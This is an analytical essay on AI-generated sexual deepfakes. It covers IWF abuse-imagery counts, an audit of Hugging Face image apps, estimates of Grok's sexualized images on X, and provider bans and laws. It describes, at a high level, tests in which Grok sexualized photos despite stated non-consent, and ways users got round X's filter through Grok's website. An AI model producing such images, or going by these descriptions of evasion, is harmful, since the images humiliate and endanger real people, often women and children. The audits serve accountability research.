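Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. (The table gives 4,590 instead of 4,512, and the reason for the difference is unclear.) InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes that these counts leave out videos. The increase is therefore measured from a low year, because the number of still images fell in 2025. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 12,600 still images,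 nearly three times as many as 2025 but only about 1.8 times as many as 2024.

None of these units counts victims. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that some creators make large sets of images of the same child. UK law also forbids this material whether or not the child exists, so the totals do not show how many real children it depicts.

AI-generated material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. The 491 reports with realistic AI-generated material are about 0.16% of the 311,610 confirmed reports of abuse material of all kinds in the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*. The true share may be higher, because analysts may mistake some AI-generated images for photographs.

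Report Remove, a service the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, provides a closer count of cases that combine nudity with a real identity. It lets people under 18 in the UK report nude or sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The monthly rate roughly doubled, from 33 to 70. IWF analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 reports contained illegal material.

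The count relies on the child's own judgment and includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Children have been able to mark images as fake only since 2025, so some of the growth may come from more of them using the option. But the count leaves out every child who does not know about the picture, has not heard of the service or is too ashamed to use it, so 420 is probably a small fraction of the real number of cases.

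In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gets most of its reports from technology companies, which scan their own services. Its totals can jump when one company starts scanning more files, even if the amount of abuse material stays the same, so they aren't comparable with the IWF's.

### What surveys ask

A survey with a representative sample can estimate what share of a population has been affected, including people who never contacted a hotline or a newspaper, but the result depends on the question. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that 40% of students and 29% of teachers in a US survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology knew of an explicit deepfake of someone associated with their school in the past school year. The 40% may include deepfakes that were not sexual. Either way, it measures how many students hear about such pictures. In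 a school of 1,000 students, a single picture of one student would produce the same 40% if 400 students heard about it, though only 0.1% of the students would be victims.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a 2024 British survey in which 13% of teenagers had some experience with nude deepfakes. Seeing one counts as experience, so this isn't the share of victims either. Both surveys predate most of the tools in the 2026 audit. Even a survey that asked directly about being a victim would miss people who don't know that deepfakes of them exist.

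### The audit of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. It also hosts "Spaces", small apps that let anyone run a model in a web browser. Its rules permit some sexual content but forbid making it without the explicit consent of the person shown, which is a combination rule. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of the European nonprofit AI Forensics examined how well the platform enforces this rule.

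Testers asked the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant on June 25, 2026 to undress a woman in a picture, using plain words and no tricks, and seven complied. These were the most prominent models, not a random sample, so the result doesn't show what share of all hosted models would comply. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out that it also doesn't mean every hosted model is unsafe.

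To avoid harming anyone, Bouchaud and Semenzin used an AI-generated picture of a woman. Strictly speaking, then, none of the seven results was nonconsensual intimate imagery, and a service that permits nude pictures of invented adults could allow all of them. But the test does show that the models did not take the cautious approach of treating every uploaded photorealistic face as real.

The audit's best-known figure, 3%, comes from a different sample. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and used a language model to review the source code of those that produce images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a 2026 letter to Hugging Face from the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee. In 3% of them, or about 15 Spaces, the developer had added code to check the output. None checked the user's request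 or the uploaded picture. The language model may have misread some of the code, and it could have missed filters in external services that the Spaces call.

Most of the roughly 15 Spaces that checked their output used Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter, which amounts to a blanket ban on explicit images. Since no Space examined requests or uploads, probably none could enforce the platform's rule about consent.

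### What users asked for

Bouchaud and Semenzin also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned only an error message. In one week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked some of the results.

| Kind of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
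| To undress or sexualize the person in an uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| About a recognizable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

About 61% of all requests therefore sought to undress or sexualize someone in a picture. For pictures of adults, this is an upper bound on the share of violations, because Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the people were real, and some real ones may have consented. They call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. That is reasonable for Spaces that do, but the true share could be lower for ordinary editing tools. Users who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and each version would have counted separately. People whom ChatGPT or Gemini had refused may also have gone looking for an alternative.

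Few of these requests involved public figures, so a filter that blocks the names and faces of celebrities would have missed more than 96% of them.

The high share of sexual requests makes a filter's blocks more likely to be correct. In the earlier worked example, only 14% of the pictures that the joint rule blocked were violations, because violations were rare. If half of the 655 requests were violations and the other sexual requests were permitted, about 92% of the blocked requests would be violations at the same error rates. The error rates might well be worse on uploaded pictures of invented people, but a filter for an image-editing tool still has a large advantage over one for a service where most nudes are of fictional adults.

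### Hugging Face's reply

Hugging Face did not answer WIRED's questions before the magazine first published its article on the audit. According to the Joint Economic Committee letter, which cites WIRED, the company later acknowledged a "gap" in some image-editing developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Bouchaud had told WIRED that the company could easily do so.

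Each Space runs its own code, and the model's publisher, the app's developer and the company that runs the computation may all be different, so a universal filter may be hard to build. But Hugging Face could test the apps instead. An August 5 update to the project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can produce nonconsensual intimate imagery. The group ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces and found some that could. This weakens the company's argument, because a host can run such a test without reading anyone's requests. However, the test shows only what an app can do. An app that undresses anyone would fail even if most of its users uploaded images of invented people, so removing every app that fails would come close to a ban on nude edits.

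Hugging Face has so far tended to act after outsiders point to particular pages. When Transformer sent it links to models for making sexual deepfakes in 2025, the company removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A year later, most of the users who had posted the models still appeared to have accounts.

### Nudify apps, open-weight models and general services

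Sexual deepfakes come from roughly three sources. The first is "nudify" apps and websites, which are made to undress people in photographs. The second is open-weight models, which run on a user's own computer or on a host such as Hugging Face. The third is general-purpose services that make images, such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

The ten leading nudify sites tracked by the publication Indicator received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months, according to its *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. One of them, Clothoff, had 1.98 million, more than twice its earlier monthly average. A combination rule makes no sense for these sites because the forbidden combination is what they sell. But they depend on other companies. Indicator found that Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools on Facebook and Instagram since September 10, so a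 stricter advertising policy at Meta might prevent some deepfakes even though Meta did not make them.

Hawkins and colleagues searched Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites for sharing models, for versions of open-weight models that someone had trained to draw a particular real person. They found nearly 35,000, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% depicted women. The download count doesn't measure how many nude pictures users made. Some users may have made only clothed portraits, but a user can also make thousands of nude pictures from one download without anyone else seeing them.

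The most widely used general services refuse plain requests to undress someone, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). They can still fail to refuse, as Grok did on a large scale (see the next section).

The three sources also overlap. A nudify site may run an open-weight model, and most of the Spaces in the audit were described as ordinary image editors. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI videos, including ones that violate nobody's consent, come disproportionately from a few models, such as the open-weight Wan 2.x. The same video could therefore be counted against the model's developer, the site that distributed the model or the app that ran it.

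Women and girls are the main targets in all three sources. Women were 95% of the people whom users of the decoy Spaces wanted to sexualize and 96% of the people in the downloadable models. In the IWF's latest count, girls appeared in 98% of the AI-generated images for which analysts had recorded age and sex. These percentages describe different populations, but they are so similar that the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of one method.

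### How much could a perfect rule prevent?

Suppose every general service enforced its combination rule without error. Let s be the share of all sexual deepfakes that people currently make with general services, and let d be the share of those that they would make with another tool instead. The share prevented would be

s × (1 − d)

If general services account for 30% of sexual deepfakes and half of the blocked ones are made elsewhere instead, a perfect rule prevents 15% of all sexual deepfakes. If 90% are made elsewhere, it prevents 3%.

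The data are not enough to calculate either number. Visits to nudify sites, model downloads and requests to decoy Spaces are different units, and none of them is a count of finished pictures.

Some evidence suggests that users and tools move to other sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that after Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Visits to Clothoff doubled while total visits to the ten leading nudify sites grew by only 4%, which suggests that much of Clothoff's growth came from other sites. But the people in these examples were already looking for such tools. A teenager who tries to undress a classmate with an app already on their phone may give up after a refusal, so d is probably lower for casual users.

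Estimating s would require tracing a sample of pictures to the tools that made them. Google can already recognize pictures from its own models when someone files a complaint. If other large companies could do the same, a hotline for adults could ask each company how many of the pictures reported to the hotline came from its models. The answers would give the general services' share of reported pictures, but their share of unreported pictures could be quite different.

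## What happened when Grok allowed nudity but not of real people?

The largest public trial of a combination rule so far involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok could draw nudity and edit photographs of real people, but xAI's rules forbade pornographic pictures of real people. From late December 2025, users asked it in huge numbers to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly on X, xAI's social network. Outsiders could therefore count the pictures, which they cannot do for most image services.

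### The written rule

xAI's acceptable use policy took effect on January 2, 2025, about a year before the surge. In it, xAI (2025) forbade "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", as well as violating someone's privacy and sexualizing children. Nothing in the policy forbade nudity as such, and in the summer of 2025 xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. In January 2026, Musk wrote on X that Grok was supposed to allow limited nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones.

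The clause on pornography did not mention consent, so it forbade a pornographic picture of a real person even if that person had asked for it. In that way it was stricter than a rule against nonconsensual intimate imagery. But it covered fewer kinds of pictures, because a picture of a woman in a bikini is not pornography by most definitions. The clause on privacy might have covered an edit that replaced a woman's clothes with a bikini, but the policy did not mention undressing people. The policy also applied to users rather than to Grok. xAI warned that it could suspend users' accounts, but did not promise that Grok would refuse their requests.

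### The surge

xAI had some warning. 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in public replies on X. The method was simple. Grok has its own account there, so a user could reply to someone's photograph, mention Grok and ask for a change, and the edited picture would appear in the same thread.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest in Grok surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to January 8, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

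Most requests for images were replies to other users' posts. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies were to somebody else's post. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. Even if every mention that wasn't a reply to another user asked for an image, at least 72% of the image requests must have been replies to other users.

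X therefore had some evidence about consent, because it could check whether the user asking for an edit had posted the photograph. This test is imperfect, since people also post pictures of others, but it would have been much better than having no test. In one thread that Bouchaud describes, a teenager posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, and Grok complied when other users then asked it to sexualize her.

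The main events of the following weeks were these.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 8–9 | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying users |
| January 10–16 | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines block Grok |
| January 12 | The British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation into X |
| January 14 | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
| January 21 – February 1 | The three countries restore access |
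| January 26 | The European Commission announces an investigation into X |

Limiting image requests to paying users did not enforce the combination rule, because subscribers could still ask for the same pictures. It did reduce the number of requests, and requiring a payment card makes it harder to open a new account after a suspension. But Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone Grok app still made pictures for non-subscribers.

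X said that its January 14 change stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). A second measure restricted generating such images of real people, but only in jurisdictions where they are illegal, according to Matthews (2026) in The Washington Times.

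The new rule still forbade a combination, now real people and revealing clothing instead of real people and pornography, and it made no exception for consent. A woman could no longer ask Grok's account to show her in a swimsuit she was thinking of buying. But X no longer had to determine who had consented, only whether a picture showed a real person in revealing clothing.

### How many pictures were there?

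Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between December 25 and January 1, at the request of about 8,500 users. Bouchaud used a small Google model to classify whether each image contained a person, how old the person appeared to be, and whether they were in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. By this measure, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is small enough to support an estimate of about half.

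Only 6% of the images showed a public figure whom the model recognized. As with the decoy apps on Hugging Face, a filter for celebrities would have missed most of the people shown.

Conger and colleagues at The New York Times analyzed 525,000 of the images posted in the first week of January. One AI model identified the images containing women, a second classified those as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualized pictures of women. At that rate, all 4.4 million images would include about 1.8 million such pictures.

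The best-known figure, three million, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X over 11 days, from December 29 to January 8. It classified them with the help of AI and reviewed some manually, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count from the sample, 12,995 sexualized images, or 65%. The estimate is then a simple multiplication:

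12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

Because the random sample was so large, sampling error would change the total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of a sexual image affects the total far more. The CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so an ordinary beach picture could count.

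| Count by | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 – January 8 | Sexualized women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | December 29 – January 8 | Sexualized men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a fourth count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours in early January. The totals from Conger and colleagues and the CCDH average about 8,300 and 11,400 an hour. These rates agree well, given how much the definitions differ. Grok almost certainly posted more than a million sexualized images in under two weeks.

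The estimate for children is less precise. The CCDH found 101 sexualized images of apparent children in its sample, which corresponds to about 23,000 in total. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that there were "at least" 23,000, but that is the middle of the range. Bouchaud found 30 images in a sample of the same size, but examined a slightly earlier period and counted only girls and young women in minimal attire.

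None of these counts measures consent. The OECD database entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all three million images nonconsensual, but the CCDH's definition would also include images of an invented woman, or of a man who asked for a joke picture of himself (as Musk did). Nobody has measured the share of nonconsensual images, but it was probably high because so many requests came under other people's posts.

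### After the restrictions

The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell quickly, to below 10% by January 13–14, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to Bouchaud's report. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had installed some safeguards. But X announced its block only on January 14, so either the company had already tightened its filters without saying so, or the limit to paying users had changed who requested images and what they requested.

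X removed old images more slowly than it stopped new ones. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some files remained available at their direct URLs after X deleted the posts.

The new filter on X was also fairly literal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

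Grok's own website and app were much less restricted than Grok on X. AI Forensics found, in work it published with WIRED, that they produced far more explicit pictures, including full nudity and sexual acts. Matthews points out that X did not mention the standalone site in its January 14 announcement, and Bouchaud told WIRED that the site would still put the person in an uploaded photograph into a bikini.

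On January 19, AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, Desmarais reports. xAI permitted nude pictures of imaginary adults, so this doesn't show that most of the conversations broke the rule. But AI Forensics also found sexualized pictures of people who appeared to be minors, which no version of the rule permitted, and reported them to French regulators.

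### A test that removed the hard part

Reuters ran the most informative retest, reported in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to make the images sexually provocative or humiliating. They invented stories in which the person shown was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

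| Dates | Requests | Sexualized pictures produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters also warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. Only seven of the 98 requests led to a message calling the request inappropriate. In some other failed cases, Grok gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew somebody else, so the number of failed requests may overstate how often a safeguard worked.

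The drop from 82% to 67% may be due to chance. With so few requests, a difference this large would occur about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed. Reuters could not tell what caused the drop.

The reporters supplied facts that a filter usually lacks. The photographs showed real people, and the accompanying text stated that they did not consent. The stories were false, but Grok had no evidence of that. A language model could have identified a violation from the request alone.

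Reuters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama the same or nearly the same requests as Grok, and they refused all of them. This shows that a commercial service could recognize these violations in January 2026. Reuters did not test how the rivals responded to permitted requests, so the results don't show whether they were enforcing a combination rule accurately.

Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so many of the pictures may have complied with the wording of xAI's 2025 clause on pornography. But X had just said it would stop Grok's account from making pictures of this kind.

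In a later test, a reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok removed his clothes on the app, on the website and through its chat interface on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. One reporter's test isn't enough to estimate how often this happened, but if Grok had become stricter only about women, its filter depended on the sex of the person shown, which the rule does not mention. In June 2026, WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women.

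xAI offered almost no public defense. Both Euronews, where Desmarais's article appeared, and Reuters received the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies". When Euronews asked Grok itself for a sexual picture on January 20, the chatbot declined and added that it could not reliably make such pictures of real people. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence, and Reuters got 29 such pictures a week later.

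### Why less minimal attire does not mean more consent

The fall from 53% to under 10% is the best evidence that the restrictions on X had some effect, but it does not show that X prevented more than four-fifths of the violations.

Suppose users make 1,000 requests to put someone in a bikini. In 900 of them the person has not consented, and in the other 100 users want to edit pictures of themselves. One filter blocks 90% of the requests at random. Another blocks exactly the 900 violations. Both let 100 bikini pictures through, so a count of pictures showing minimal attire would be the same for both. But the first filter lets 90 violations through, and the second lets through none.

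Researchers cannot calculate recall or the false alarm rate from the public posts, because a blocked request looks the same whether X was right or wrong to block it. Nobody recorded what the people in the pictures wanted, either.

The measure can also miss violations. A picture of a woman in a leotard, in a sexual pose she never agreed to, may not count as showing minimal attire. If users moved to Grok's website after X restricted the public account, the share on X would fall while violations elsewhere rose.

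### The rule and the law in late 2026

xAI has since rewritten its policy, which now carries the company name SpaceXSI. The version in force since August 14, 2026 forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", as well as altering someone's likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context. With this wording, SpaceXSI (2026) closed the most obvious gap in the old policy, because an edit can now break the rule without being pornographic. The clause still makes no exception for people who consent.

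Consent matters only in the company's complaint procedure, where xAI can hear from the person shown.

Ofcom's investigation into X was still open in October 2026, with no finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The investigation does not cover the standalone Grok service, where the more explicit pictures were. In February, Ofcom (2026) pointed to limits in how Britain's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots.

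The European Commission's case was also unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. In France, investigators searched X's Paris offices in February, and in April Musk did not attend a hearing to which prosecutors had summoned him. Irish police had 244 investigations related to Grok by March, about half of them involving child sexual abuse material.

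California's attorney general ordered X and Grok in January to stop producing nonconsensual explicit images, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI that month over sexualized pictures of her. The city of Baltimore and three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and the British member of parliament Jess Asato sued in June. The suits' claims about xAI's safeguards and training data are allegations rather than findings.

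### What failed?

The wording of the 2025 policy was part of the problem because it did not clearly forbid most of what users were asking for. A team could have followed it faithfully by building a pornography filter that still allowed the bikini pictures. But Grok also sexualized children, which the policy had always forbidden. Clearer wording was necessary but made little difference by itself. After X announced a rule that named bikinis, Grok still produced most of the pictures Reuters requested.

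The difficulty of detecting real people does not explain the failure on X. The typical request concerned a photograph that somebody had posted, which was good evidence that the person was real. X cut the share of images showing minimal attire by more than 40 percentage points within two weeks, which would have been impossible if it had needed a new detection method. The explanation is more plausible on Grok's website and app, at least for pictures made from a written description, because xAI permits nude pictures of invented adults there and has to distinguish them from lookalikes of real people. Neither xAI nor its critics have published how often it gets this right, so least is known about the part of the case that most closely tests the rule.

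The evidence for uneven enforcement is much stronger. In the same week, AI Forensics found far fewer revealing pictures on X but full nudity on Grok's own site. Some of this difference was legitimate, since xAI permitted nudity of imaginary adults. But the site also accepted edits of real people that X had publicly ruled out, so users could avoid the rule by using the site instead.

The evidence suggests that xAI enforced the rule so unevenly mostly because it was unwilling to do more. The company left a known problem in place for months, and its first response to the surge was to charge for the feature. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports, and in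 one it classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

X also had a commercial reason to hesitate. On January 6, its head of product announced that engagement had reached the highest level in the company's history, without mentioning the pictures. This doesn't prove that X delayed to keep the traffic. A very small team could have been overwhelmed, and separate products may need separate filters. But xAI chose the size of the team, and short staffing is a poor excuse for leaving the image editor on its website open while restricting the same edits on X.

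## Why do providers ban a whole attribute instead?

Grok permitted nudity, but most well-known image services do not. Google and Midjourney forbid sexual pictures whether or not they show a real person. Civitai, a site for sharing open-weight models, permits sexual pictures but has banned pictures of real people. In principle, either ban rules out sexual deepfakes.

### What the written rules forbid

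Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* have one of the broadest bans, covering nudity, sexualized imagery and even people in showers. Users may depict real people, famous or not, unless someone could use the picture to harass, defame or otherwise harm them. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids sexually explicit content, such as pornography, and separately forbids nonconsensual intimate imagery. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

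Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images based on a real person, "regardless of context or rating". This includes fan art of a film character with the actor's face, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones.

OpenAI's position is less clear because its products block much more than its written policy forbids. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "non-consensual intimate content" but contain no general ban on sexual content for adults, so they resemble a combination rule. Yet Sora 2's filters blocked sexual material with or without a real person, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

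| Provider | Nudity and sexual content | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No general ban in the usage policies, but its products restrict it | Allowed, with limits on deception and on edits without consent |
| Google | Explicit content forbidden, with possible exceptions | Allowed, except to deceive people or violate their rights |
| Midjourney | Forbidden | Allowed, except to harass or harm |
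| Civitai | Allowed | Forbidden since May 2025 |

The limit on edits comes from OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), which requires explicit consent from any real person in the picture. OpenAI has relaxed other rules about real people. According to AiNews, in 2025 it began to let ChatGPT users make pictures of public figures such as Donald Trump, and described this as a move away from blanket refusals.

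Some companies do have a combination rule for nudity. Adobe permits nudity in content shared on its services if it is behind a mature-content warning, and forbids deepfake nudity. But this rule covers material that users store or share, so Adobe can act on a complaint about a particular picture.

### OpenAI's plans for adult content

OpenAI has considered a combination rule for images. In May 2024, Joanne Jang, who helped write its rules for model behavior, told NPR the company wanted to discuss whether it should always ban erotic text and nude images. She said nudity was important in some creative work (Michigan Public, 2024), but enabling deepfakes was "out of the question" (Reason).

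In October 2025, OpenAI announced a narrower plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised erotica in ChatGPT for adults who verified their age. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. According to Parameter, this "adult mode" would have allowed explicit text but not explicit images, audio or video. It would therefore not have tested whether OpenAI could permit nude pictures and still prevent sexual deepfakes.

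OpenAI twice delayed the feature and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributed the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on other products. The company still had no launch date in September.

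### When is a ban worth its cost?

In the earlier worked example, the joint rule refuses a request only when both detectors fire. A ban on nudity stops 190 more of the 1,000 violations than the joint rule, but it also refuses 90,250 more of the 100,000 permitted requests. The ban therefore does less total harm only if a missed violation is more than 475 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

Many people would accept that ratio. Someone who cannot get a nude picture of an invented person usually loses little, whereas a fake nude can humiliate a real person for years. But a refusal matters more to some users, such as an illustrator who needs the picture for paid work.

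The break-even ratio also depends on the service. At the error rates in the example, the ban catches another 19% of violations and refuses another 90.25% of permitted nudes, so

break-even ratio = (0.9025 / 0.19) × permitted nudes per violation = 4.75 × permitted nudes per violation

The example has 100 permitted nudes for each violation. The decoy image editors on Hugging Face received only about 1.4 permitted sexual requests per violation, if half of the 655 requests to undress or sexualize someone were violations, as assumed earlier. With that mix, the break-even ratio would be about 7, and a ban would be much easier to justify. This suggests a compromise in which a service forbids nude edits of uploaded photographs of people but permits nude pictures made from written descriptions.

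Better detection of real people weakens the case for a ban because the joint rule catches more violations. If the likeness detector's recall rose from 80% to 90% with no more false alarms, the ban would stop only 95 more violations than the joint rule, and the break-even ratio would double to 950.

The figures also help explain why a general image service would usually ban nudity rather than pictures of real people. If the service in the example blocked every picture the likeness detector flagged, it would stop 800 violations, only 40 more than the joint rule. It would also wrongly block 250 more nudes and four-fifths of all ordinary portraits of real people. This could suit a site like Civitai if few of its users want portraits, but it would make little sense for a chatbot that people use to edit family photographs.

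### Who bears the cost?

The provider chooses the rule, but the person in the picture suffers most of the harm from a missed violation, and the user bears most of the loss from a refusal. The provider itself loses sales when it refuses a request, and faces fines, lawsuits or bad publicity when it misses a violation.

Suppose a provider earns five cents from each permitted picture. Refusing 475 of them costs it $23.75. If a missed violation costs the provider more than that on average, a ban saves it money, whatever the harm to anyone else. A 1-in-2,000 chance of a $50,000 penalty would be enough, since it costs $25 on average. But if the provider earns a dollar per picture, a missed violation would have to cost it more than $475. A company that earns a lot from adult content therefore has more reason to permit nudity, and may tolerate more violations.

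The person depicted is often not a customer and has no say in the provider's decision. Laws and business partners can influence that decision, but they differ in what they target and how strongly they favor a ban.

| Pressure | Main target | Does it favor a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | The image and the person who publishes it | A little |
| EU ban on nudification | The tool, and people who use it for this purpose | Not by its wording, but perhaps in practice |
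| UK laws | The tool, the image and the user | Perhaps, for general-purpose tools |
| Apple's rule on nudification apps | The tool | Yes, for apps that edit photographs |
| Google's advertising rule | The tool | Strongly |
| Payment companies | The whole service | Strongly |

### The American duty to remove images

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing nonconsensual intimate images, whether authentic or synthetic, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must identify the image and include a signature, contact details and a good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent to publication, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder*.

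A platform can permit nudity and still comply with the law if it responds quickly to complaints, because the complaint includes the evidence about consent. The law gives platforms a reason to ban nudity only because a service without it should receive fewer valid complaints.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal duty, says it can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. The law firm Reed Smith notes that a single complaint is enough to establish a violation if it shows that the platform received a valid request and left the image up. A platform that doubts a complaint therefore has a strong incentive to remove the image anyway.

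The FTC (2026) also reminds platforms that they have to remove duplicates. It recommends sharing hashes, short codes calculated from a file, so that other services can recognize the same image. Hashes work for copies but do little to stop an image generator from making a new picture of the same person.

### The European rule on tools

The European Union regulates the tool directly. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban systems that make realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on December 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

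A provider breaks the rule by offering a system intended for such pictures, or by offering, without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them. A user breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such pictures.

The law is itself a combination rule. It allows nude pictures of unidentifiable people, and medical or clothes-fitting apps that show a real person's body with that person's consent. The provider of a system intended to make intimate pictures of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

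The law also permits some edits of pictures that are already intimate. For example, someone may change the background of a nude photograph but may not make the photograph more revealing without consent. A filter that followed the law closely would have to compare the picture before and after the edit.

A ban on nudity may still be the safest way to comply. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden pictures or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, but the law doesn't specify what share of violations they must catch. A provider with a joint rule might catch 76% and not know whether a regulator would consider that sufficient. A ban would catch more violations but also block more lawful pictures. The AI Act's penalties for prohibited practices go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue.

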